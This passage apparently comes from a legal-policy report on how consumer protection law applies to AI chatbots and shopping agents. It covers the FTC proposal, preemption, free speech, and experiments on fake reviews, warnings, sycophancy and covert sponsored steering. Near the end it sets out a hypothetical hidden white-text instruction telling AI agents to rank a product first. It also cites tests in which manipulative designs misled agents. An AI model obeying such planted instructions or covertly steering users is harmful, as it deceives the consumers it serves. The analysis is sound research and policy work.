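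But career breaks might predict weaker performance in some jobs, and then the employer would want to know about the trade-off. The attorneys general go too far when they write that none of these modifications reduces accuracy. Some surely do, and a legislature may reasonably decide that the loss of accuracy is worth it.

The two readings lead to the same result if the developer secretly adds five points to every woman's score. The FTC would call that deception, and the attorneys general could hardly defend it as compliance with the law, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test results by sex.

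Disclosure would settle most of this. The developer could write in its sales documents that the software ignores career breaks to reduce the risk of sex discrimination, and that this may change the rankings. The employer could then decide whether to buy it. The notice would not help a rejected applicant, who is not the customer and has to rely on discrimination law.

### Colorado's law and the claim that it is displaced

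Federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. The FTC admitted that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argued that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. It also argued that complying with such a law is no defence to a federal deception charge.

Colorado's present law doesn't obviously require companies to deceive anyone. According to a comment by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), from 1 January 2027 it will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It requires developers to supply documentation and deployers to notify the people affected, and it divides responsibility between them when someone sues for discrimination under existing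 state law. The FTC nevertheless reads the law as requiring companies to avoid output that might lead to unequal outcomes. A developer worried about liability might adjust its software to avoid such output, but that would be its own choice about how to reduce its legal risk.

US courts usually find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The first kind of conflict is hard to show here because the FTC's remedy is disclosure. The developer of the hiring tool could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC by making its adjustment and disclosing it, as Steptoe points out to its clients. The FTC could show this kind of conflict only if a state required the adjustment and also forbade the company to disclose it.

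The proposal's likely supporters give it little support on this point. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favours uniform federal AI policy over a patchwork of state rules, and it agrees with the FTC that too much regulation can impede innovation. But it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act as well. The one precedent the FTC cited concerned natural gas, where Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control, whereas Section 5 has operated alongside state consumer laws for generations. ICLE suggests that the FTC may only have meant that obeying a state law is no defence, a point the three advocacy groups also accept.

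A policy statement could not displace Colorado's law even if the FTC were right about the conflict. The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can decide whether a state law is displaced. The three groups note that the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against the broadband company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". A separate section of Trump's order calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could override them alone.

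Companies may still respond to the proposal, because an FTC investigation is expensive. A developer that wants to avoid one might drop its bias testing without waiting for a court to rule. The groups call this kind of pressure "jawboning".

### Objections from free speech

The strongest opposition came from organisations that disagree on many other issues. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, called the proposal a thinly veiled attempt to override state regulation and said it raised significant First Amendment concerns. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw it, while ICLE asked for substantial revision.

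All three groups argue that a company expresses its judgement when it chooses training data and decides how a model should answer. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated the way social media platforms select and arrange posts as protected expression, and several lower courts have said the same about search results. The groups write that nobody would call it consumer protection if an agency told newspapers that, because they had promised to report the truth, they must either change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice about their ideology.

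The comparison is persuasive for the FTC's main example. Officials would have to settle on an undistorted version of history to decide whether a company had distorted it to correct an injustice. The FTC also showed which distortions it had in mind by calling "so-called 'equity'" an ulterior aim. The three groups point out that a later commission could apply the same reasoning to answers about climate science or vaccines.

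The free-speech objection is less persuasive for specific claims about a product. A newspaper that advertised its restaurant reviews as unpaid while charging the restaurants could be sued over the advertisement. The judge in the Character.AI case also did not settle whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

ICLE adds that no reasonable user could expect perfect accuracy, because the companies disclaim it. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek publish similar warnings. ICLE considers "truth-seeking" too vague to count as a promise. But warning users about accidental errors does not tell them that the company has slanted the answers on purpose. ICLE's argument is stronger when it says that the FTC should look for a concrete claim and prove that it was false.

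The FTC's disclosure plan also raises a constitutional problem. The government can generally require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. The three groups argue that the FTC would instead make a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, which few companies believe about themselves. They would prefer factual disclosures, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation). In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Disclosing system prompts would expose crude steering but not a slant the developer introduced in training.

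The critics accept more of the theory than their tone suggests. ICLE agrees that AI companies are subject to the FTC Act, that the FTC was right to rely on deception rather than unfairness, and that it can pursue false marketing claims. Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026), commenting for the libertarian Cato Institute, agree that state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urge the FTC to use its own powers with restraint. The three groups concede that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

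The attorneys general agree that companies can be liable for what they tell the public about their models. Arizona's attorney general, who signed their comment, can bring her claim about ChatGPT's flattery under the state's own statute, without relying on the FTC's assumption that everyone expects accuracy by default.

### Accurate compared with what?

To decide whether an answer misled someone, a court applying an effect-based test needs a baseline for what that person was entitled to expect. Air Canada's chatbot was easy to judge because the airline had a refund policy, and the clinic in Hamm was easy to judge because whether its doctors were specialists was a matter of fact. The FTC's proposal needs a baseline for every answer that a general chatbot can give.

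The attorneys general and the three groups reply that no untouched, neutral model exists for a company to depart from. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which leaves it able to continue a passage but not much use for answering questions. They then train it further, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Someone has to decide which texts to include, who compares the answers and what counts as better. The law firm ZwillGen likewise argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means.

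This objection refutes the idea that models are naturally accurate and that steering moves them away from accuracy, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that steering misleads people. Editors shape every encyclopedia, yet readers can still catch a false date in one. The three groups themselves accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, and that accuracy is easy to define for a medical system that sorts scans into known categories.

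How well the FTC's theory works depends on the question a user asks. If someone asks when a war ended, the answer can be checked against the historical record, and a developer that trained its model to give a different year would be deceiving people on almost any view. If someone asks for the best washing machine under $600, there may be no single right answer, but people expect the recommendation to be disinterested. A chatbot that secretly favoured brands paying a commission would violate that expectation, and EU law already bans search results that hide paid placement. If someone asks whether the minimum wage should go up, people disagree about what a good answer is. Some may want the arguments on both sides and others a verdict, so a court would have no common expectation by which to judge the answer.

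The FTC's main example, a model trained to correct "historical injustices", is nearer the hard end of this range because people often disagree about how to tell that history. The example is also hypothetical: the FTC wrote only that a company "could be tempted" to do this. ICLE complains that, beyond a few straightforward examples, the proposal does not identify which practices would break the law. This is an awkward basis for a new theory, since the FTC had cancelled its order against Rytr partly because the complaint lacked facts.

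In February 2024 Google stopped its AI tool from producing images of people after a public outcry over historical scenes in which it had changed the race of the figures. ICLE cites the episode as proof that the market punishes slanted products quickly, though it also shows that a developer can steer a model away from the facts without telling users. In 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that Grok's record is exactly what the proposal describes and that the FTC has never acted on it, which they take as a sign of political favouritism. The unauthorised change would also give xAI a defence under the FTC's theory, since a company that did not intend the slant may not have broken its promise to aim for the best answer.

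Grok would nevertheless make a better test case than anything in the proposal. xAI had advertised it as truth-seeking, its replies were public, and users asking about baseball would not expect to read about South African farmers. The FTC would still have to prove what reasonable users took "truth-seeking" to mean. The commissioners can often work out what a simple advertisement conveys by reading it. For AI answers, the three groups observe, the FTC offered no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for the claims they make.

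## Experiments on what consumers notice and understand

The FTC offered no evidence of what chatbot users expect, but researchers have measured how people respond to AI-written reviews, chatbot warnings, labelled ads and sponsored recommendations. They usually ran online experiments with paid participants. Few of the researchers had consumer law in mind, so their questions only partly match those a court would ask.

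### Reviews and images

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to imagine they worked in Amazon's quality department and to sort 50 product reviews into real and fake. Half were real reviews from Amazon's home and kitchen section. ChatGPT wrote the other half from product descriptions, with instructions to add typos, slang and occasional criticism, as real reviewers do.

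Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones to be real. Those who were confident or knew chatbots well did no better than the others. Participants were most suspicious of praise, and often mistook customers' enthusiastic five-star reviews for fakes while missing fake reviews that complained. A seller who invents one-star reviews of a competitor may therefore find it easier to deceive consumers than the company that invented Dana R.

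This is good evidence that a fake review is likely to mislead, which is the first element of deception. It also bears on unfairness, because shoppers cannot reasonably avoid a harm that careful reading does not reveal. A business that buys such reviews can plausibly say that the wording did not give them away. Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading AI models, which scored between 36% and 50%. The model that had written the fakes classified almost every review as real.

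However, "fake" in this experiment meant written by AI, so a review by the other Dana R., the real customer who used a chatbot, would have counted as fake. The researchers also treated all the Amazon reviews as genuine, although they cited a UK government estimate that at least one in ten reviews on such sites is probably fake. Participants knew that some reviews were fake and judged each one in isolation. Real shoppers are less suspicious, but they can check a reviewer's history or look for a verified-purchase badge.

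Studies disagree on how well people can identify AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures in a web test and were right 54% of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately used difficult ones, while in the other experiment the success rate for individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Image models have improved since both tests. The overview *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that participants in a large cross-country study often did no better than chance with images, audio or text.

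Advertisers have a commercial reason to choose AI-generated images that pass as human work. *AI in disguise* covers more than 16 billion showings of online ads by over 7,000 advertisers. Ads with AI-generated images drew more clicks than ads with human-made ones, but only if the images did not look like AI. A summary from the Technical University of Munich, apparently of the same research, adds that people judged that about 59% of the AI ads could be human-made.

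Whether viewers notice the AI often doesn't matter under consumer law, and it didn't in the WiggyDog case. The image experiments measure whether people are mistaken about how a picture was made, but an advertiser who breaks the law usually does so by misleading them about the product.

### Warnings that a chatbot may be wrong

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a warning worded much like those the Italian authority accepted. In each of three ambiguous cases, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the one they had rejected. Half also saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Those students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% in the group that did not see the warning.

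The paper's title is a little too strong for this evidence. Students in both groups rarely took the advice, so the warning could do little to make them more careful. They changed their minds so rarely that the trial also could not rule out that the warning had roughly halved or doubled the odds of their doing so. The cases had no clearly right answer, so nobody could say whether following ChatGPT was a mistake.

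*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a better result for warnings. 400 Americans answered logic questions from a law school admission test, or estimated quantities, before and after seeing a chatbot's advice, which was wrong half the time. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it worked better than highlighting the words the model was unsure about. On the estimates, the reminder made people move less towards the chatbot's number, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad. It did not significantly improve people's final answers in either task.

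That reminder was part of the answer, and participants saw it for about ten minutes. The researchers acknowledge that a line under the chat box may have much less effect on someone who has seen it every day for a year. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tried. They thought it more promising to tell users where a system tends to fail, though the evidence for that is thin. They also found very little research on chatbots like Air Canada's, which answer on behalf of the organisation whose rules they describe.

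Other measures look more useful than a general warning:

- In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations made them more likely to accept it.
- In a 2023 experiment on choosing a product, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people using an AI search tool relied too much on its errors. They caught substantially more of them when the tool highlighted its answers according to its confidence.

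These results suggest that a company can correct a misleading impression without protecting consumers. Once a company has clearly said that its chatbot makes mistakes, it is hard to accuse it of implying the opposite, and the deception test may require nothing more. But the experiments give little reason to think, as the Italian authority did, that a single line would much change people's decisions about health, money and law. They also make it harder for a company to defend itself against an unfairness charge by arguing that its warning made the harm avoidable.

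### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the effect of disclosing the kind of flattery that Arizona accuses OpenAI of hiding. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

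The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The measurements were not precise enough to rule out a small benefit.

People who saw a flattery warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Although this is a small effect on a stated intention, Arizona could cite it as some evidence that the information is material to the choice of a chatbot. And if informed users are still influenced, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that disclosure makes the harm reasonably avoidable. OpenAI could answer that no ordinary version of ChatGPT is instructed to treat everything a user does as morally acceptable, and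 that a study of adults in one short conversation is weak evidence about teenagers who use a chatbot for several months.

### Labels on AI-made advertisements

The largest reported effect of an AI label on advertising comes from a study by researchers at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely by generative AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, and that telling people about the AI cut the click rate by 31.5%. The second figure comes from a field test, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If a human expert's ad got 1,000 clicks, the best AI version would get about 1,190 without a label and, if the full loss applied to it, about 815 with one.

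Other experiments have found much smaller effects or none, though they measured different things. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, 614 people rated anti-vaping ads. Ads with an AI label did not score significantly differently from ads credited to a health authority. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read arguments about public policy. Almost 95% believed the label saying who or what had written the text, but the arguments were about equally persuasive under every label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people preferred ChatGPT's ads to those of human experts. Telling people who had made the ads reduced this preference but did not reverse it.

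These results may be compatible, because a slight dislike of AI is enough to keep someone scrolling past an ad, while someone who has already read an argument can judge its content. *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion* found that disclosure lowered people's opinion of the clothes, but in that experiment AI had designed the clothes themselves. None of this shows how a label affects sales of an ordinary product with an AI-made ad, because people who click on an ad may not buy the product.

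If the drop in clicks is real, it suggests that AI origin is material to some consumers. A click could even be a transactional decision in EU law, since the Court of Justice held in 2013 that this concept covers a decision to enter a shop. But leaving out a material fact does not always mislead people. The law has long protected people who care how a product is made, which is why it mattered that nobody could show Henry's boots were handmade. It is less clear that an advertiser misleads customers by not telling them how it made a picture that shows the boots accurately.

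AI labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images. But the labels also made participants more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have taken the absence of a label as a sign that a claim was true. A seller who advertised a toy puppy with footage of a live one would benefit from that mistake, because real footage would carry no AI label.

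The wording of a label also affects the result. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" changed what people believed about a social media post but not whether they said they would share it. Three labels that did not mention AI reduced the intention to share in the first experiment, but the effects were smaller in the second. This fits the older idea in consumer law that a useful disclosure corrects a particular false impression.

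### Shopping assistants

Advertisers already try to influence what people buy, so a chatbot that does the same is not automatically a legal problem. But a customer may mistake its recommendation for neutral advice. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to show that a chatbot could shift people's choices without their noticing.

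In ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which 265 people received 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept the change. Those who consulted ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. People whose chatbot was instructed to promote more expensive items spent over a euro more on average. The extra spending did not lead to better-rated purchases, although star ratings are a crude measure of quality.

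The standard chatbots are harder for the law to address. Nobody had told them to raise spending, and Zac and Gal attribute much of the increase to the chatbots' tendency to favor well-known brands over best-sellers. If the advice contains no false statement and serves no hidden sponsor, it is difficult to say what the company misrepresented. Under the FTC's proposed theory of steering, this unintended tendency would probably count as a limitation of the technology.

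Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied deliberate steering. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The score in the last column is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero.

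| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

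Talking to a chatbot made little difference alone, but instructing it to persuade nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books compared with the search page. The models rarely made false claims about the books. They described the sponsored ones warmly and at length, and gave the rest short, flat descriptions or added doubts about them. The doubts and flat descriptions were the tactics most closely associated with successful persuasion. A regulator who checked each sentence for falsehoods would have found little, so a deception case would have to rest on the overall impression of impartial advice or on the failure to disclose the sponsorship.

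The label and the warning lowered the share only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a gap of about ten points, so they may have missed a modest effect. They also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with a separate group of volunteers.

But this result alone does not show that the disclosure was legally inadequate. A seller may persuade people who know that it is selling, and a customer who picks a sponsored book after reading the label may simply find the book appealing. The low detection score is also ambiguous. Some participants may have said they saw no bias because the chatbot had openly told them which books it was promoting.

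Later in the experiment, participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and could change their choice after the researchers explained the steering. In the three groups whose chatbot tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the group that used the search page. Only around a third had initially kept their books, so roughly one in seven of those who had changed their minds. That looks like direct evidence of materiality. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels all along, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they later found important.

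The stakes were low, since the books cost $7.40 on average and most participants preferred a dollar. People buying a car or a pension would presumably take more care, but they would also have more to lose.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a disclosure that did reduce a chatbot's influence, though on political opinions. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated, the shift was 13.1 points. The label added almost no information, because 98–99% of every group already knew that they were talking to an AI chatbot. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position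 it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

The book buyers had also been warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, so it is not obvious why the political disclosure worked so much better. It was more specific about the method, and reading that a chatbot has instructions to conceal its purpose would put most people on guard. An argument about policy may also be easier to resist than a pleasant description of a novel. No experiment has yet shown shoppers a sales chatbot's actual instructions. That test would be useful to the FTC, whose critics suggested disclosing system prompts instead of its proposed notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that these disclosures are reliable only if companies write them honestly, and they want them to be binding and open to audit.

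Companies may not have built anything like the chatbots in these experiments. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that in most earlier research, researchers wrote the questions themselves and sent them to the models through programming interfaces. Consumer apps add their own instructions, search results and ads. The experiments therefore show what current models can do to shoppers when a company tells them to, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to prove that any company has done it.

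### Manipulative designs that nobody requested

In all the sponsored-book conditions, someone had decided to promote the books, but language models can also produce manipulative material when the user has asked only for a web page. In *"Create a Fear of Missing Out"*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build parts of an imaginary online shop with ChatGPT, then to use neutral language to have it improve them for a business goal, such as selling more. All 20 sites contained at least one deceptive design, and most participants were satisfied with the results. *Deception at Scale* (2025) then examined more than 1,000 shopping components, such as checkout pages, generated by several models, and over half contained a deceptive design. This is not very surprising, because models learn from existing websites, many of which use these tricks.

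As with hallucinations, basic liability does not depend on the shop owner's intent. Suppose a model adds a countdown clock to a shop's checkout page, and the clock restarts whenever someone reloads the page. The clock misleads customers who hurry because of it, and the EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.

Intention matters more when a regulator seeks a penalty that depends on knowledge. An owner who never tested the clock can truthfully say they did not know about it, at least until the first complaint. It is harder to decide what the model's provider knew. Published experiments showing that a model regularly adds false urgency to shop pages might give its provider the "reason to know" that was missing from the Rytr complaint, though here the provider's customers would not know they were deceiving anybody.

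Fewer people may soon read these pages themselves as shoppers delegate purchases to AI agents. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports a test with 700 web tasks in which manipulative designs steered AI agents to the wrong outcome in over 70% of cases, compared with 31% for people. Larger, more capable models were more susceptible. Newer agents may do better, but the result raises a question about which injuries consumers can reasonably avoid. A person who would have noticed a pre-ticked box for travel insurance may never see it if an agent books the flight.

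## Official reviews and the laws that do depend on AI origin

Several governments have asked whether general consumer law is adequate for AI. The Australian Treasury concluded in 2025 that it mostly is, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in 2026 that the law already covers their AI agents. The European Commission wants to keep the general rules and add specific ones. Other lawmakers have adopted or planned rules that apply only when AI made an advertisement or is holding a conversation.

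### Australia's review

The Australian Consumer Law applies equally to every industry. Like Section 5, it bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business. It also guarantees minimum standards for goods and services and makes manufacturers liable for unsafe goods. The Australian Treasury published a discussion paper on AI in October 2024, took public responses for four weeks, held two roundtables and compared the law with those of the EU, the UK and Singapore. Its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law's general principles "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI.

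The Treasury also considered the existing remedies, manufacturers' defences and regulator's powers broadly adequate. It suggested small amendments on which software counts as "goods", who counts as the "manufacturer" when several companies contribute to an AI product, and how the defences work when a manufacturer keeps some control over a product after selling it.

Some respondents wanted more leniency for hallucinations, because a business can break the Australian ban even if it acted honestly and reasonably, and this might deter small firms from using AI. The Treasury refused to reopen the point. It gave the example of a small business that pays a large supplier $1,000 a month for a support chatbot, which then misleads the business's customers. The small business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover from the supplier. The law treats most purchases under $100,000 as consumer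 purchases and guarantees that they are fit for purpose, though the business would have to prove that the chatbot's mistake breached this guarantee. A similar rule could have helped Aesthetify, the German clinic that blamed its contractor, without weakening its patients' position.

Respondents also pointed out that a factual error is easier to prove than an omission or a subtle influence on someone's judgement. In response, the Treasury gave the example of a shop whose chatbot recommends appliances. A chatbot that covers only the shop's own range does not necessarily mislead anyone by failing to mention a cheaper model elsewhere, but it may do so if the shop has let customers expect a comparison of the whole market. The Treasury added that nobody can reasonably expect a business to disclose something it does not know. That rule is harder to apply to a general chatbot that favours famous brands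 than to a shop with a catalogue, because the chatbot's maker may never have looked for the tendency.

The review is least convincing on psychological harm. Several respondents worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. The statute excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness from "personal injury", no court has applied the liability rules for unsafe goods to psychological harm, and no recall has been based on it. The Treasury replied that courts interpret loss and damage broadly and that such a recall might be possible. These are predictions about untested powers, and they also depend on the unsettled line between goods and services. Compulsory recalls and liability for safety defects apply to goods, and a chatbot accessed through a website looks more like a service. The Treasury treated that line as a matter of clarity, but it might decide whether a family like Sewell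 Setzer's has a claim.

Most respondents opposed a mandatory safety standard for AI products, and the Treasury found no evidence to support one yet. But the Treasury had mainly asked for opinions and did not test products or count injuries. Its consultation also closed before most of the American lawsuits over chatbot conversations began.

In a 2025 Treasury press release, *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence*, the Australian government promised to consult the states and territories on the minor changes and make them when appropriate. It had separately announced a general ban on unfair trading practices, including manipulative online design. The ban is not specific to AI, but it would probably do more to limit the steering of consumers than the review's minor changes.

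### Britain's guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as checking a complaint and paying a refund. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, is short guidance for businesses that use them. Its main message is that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

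Under the CMA's guidance, a business should consider labelling its AI agent if customers might otherwise be misled into thinking they are dealing with a person. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, and it creates no new duties. Still, the CMA's reading of the law matches the Hamm court's decision about a chatbot, and the CMA's power to fine gives businesses a reason to follow the guidance. The law firm TLT reports that the CMA published a wider policy paper on agents and consumers the same day, after a group of four regulators had asked for views on the subject in late 2025.

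### The European Commission's proposal

The Commission reviewed the law in a "Fitness Check", published in October 2024, before proposing to change it. The review evaluated the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and two other consumer directives from 2017 to 2023. The Commission concluded that all three were still necessary and that their general principles had worked, but gaps and legal uncertainty remained. ChatGPT was available for only about the last year of that period, so the review offers little evidence about generative AI.

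The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the 2005 directive and replace it with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The regulation would keep the directive's general ban, its tests for misleading and aggressive practices and its list of practices that are always unfair. It would add a chapter on manipulative interfaces, influencer marketing, addictive design and other digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the 2005 directive remains the law for now.

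Two changes in the general part would matter for chatbots even though they don't mention AI. First, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. That would strengthen the Italian authority's argument that consumer law covers free chatbots. It would also narrow the gap in the law on conversations that sell nothing, because a companion app that made a lonely user feel guilty about logging off would be influencing a transactional decision. Second, vulnerability could come from a serious personal circumstance as well as from age or disability, so a recently bereaved person might qualify.

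The Commission could also investigate some cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. An effect-based test is of little use against a large foreign provider if the only authority willing to act is a national one that cannot collect its fines.

Before the Commission published its proposal, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued in a consultation response that existing laws already dealt with manipulative design, addictive features and misleading ads. The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, cites that figure but objects that the proposal leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves.

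### Who reads the advertisement when software does the shopping

Suppose Marta asks an AI agent to find an air purifier under €200 for her son, who has asthma. The agent reads twenty product pages, including the one with the invented review by Dana R., and buys the purifier on that page. EU law protects the average consumer, but here no person has read the page.

The seller could argue that it deceived only a program. This defence should fail, since the practice only has to be likely to change the average consumer's decision, and people could read the same page. The agent was also acting for Marta. In August 2026 a US appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that the court, on the evidence so far, regarded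 the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems. The case concerned computer misuse, not deception, but the same reasoning would treat what the agent read on the page as a statement to Marta.

Now suppose that the seller removes the fake review and adds a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI agent that reads the page to rank this purifier first. People cannot see the line, and it says nothing false about the purifier, so the ban on misleading actions fits badly. The directive's general ban looks more promising. Hiding instructions for other people's software falls short of the care expected of an honest trader, and Marta ends up with a purifier that she might not otherwise have bought. But a court would still have to decide whose behaviour to use as the standard, and it would have at least three options:

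- **A person reading the page.** This is the traditional standard, but the hidden line has no effect on such a reader. A correction buried in the small print might mislead that reader even though the agent read it without difficulty.
- **An average agent.** Agents differ too much and change too quickly to provide a stable standard. Sellers could also hardly know which agent would visit.
- **A person shopping through an agent.** This consumer chooses an agent with reasonable care, gives it sensible instructions and expects it to compare products on their merits.

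The last option is the most workable. The directive already lets a court consider the average member of a group that a practice targets, and a line written for AI agents targets the people who use them. The court would then have to decide how closely a careful person supervises an agent. It seems reasonable to expect Marta to check the price and the seller's name, but not to search twenty pages for hidden text, since she delegated the task to avoid reading them.

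The average consumer benchmark was already disputed before AI agents became an issue. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for an updated definition, while DIGITALEUROPE warned that redefining the term would create vague standards. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) found no need for a fundamental change and suggested writing the EU court's recent case law into the new act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, wanted the act to clarify how the benchmark applies when an agent acts for someone. The question is still open, and Sibony and colleagues list AI agents among the parts of the proposal that need closer study.

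Marta may be at greater risk from the provider that runs her agent than from any seller. CMS's *AI shopping agents* points out that a provider earning commission on each sale could put a false countdown next to its request for her approval. The usual test works well here because the provider is a trader and Marta is the consumer reading its messages.

The Commission has proposed a more specific rule in Article 26. When people first use an agent that can make contracts for them, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, it would have to disclose this and get the buyer's confirmation whatever setting the buyer chose. Legal 500 observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while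 one funded by commissions would have to keep asking for confirmation. Financial services would be exempt.

Dolejš reports in the Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Busch considers these rules the most innovative part of the proposal and sees the disclosure as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The rules should make hidden commissions much riskier for providers, but they may do less for a busy buyer. If Marta's agent makes 40 purchases a month and earns commission on 25, she will get 25 requests and may soon approve them without reading them. In the e-book experiment, most people who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

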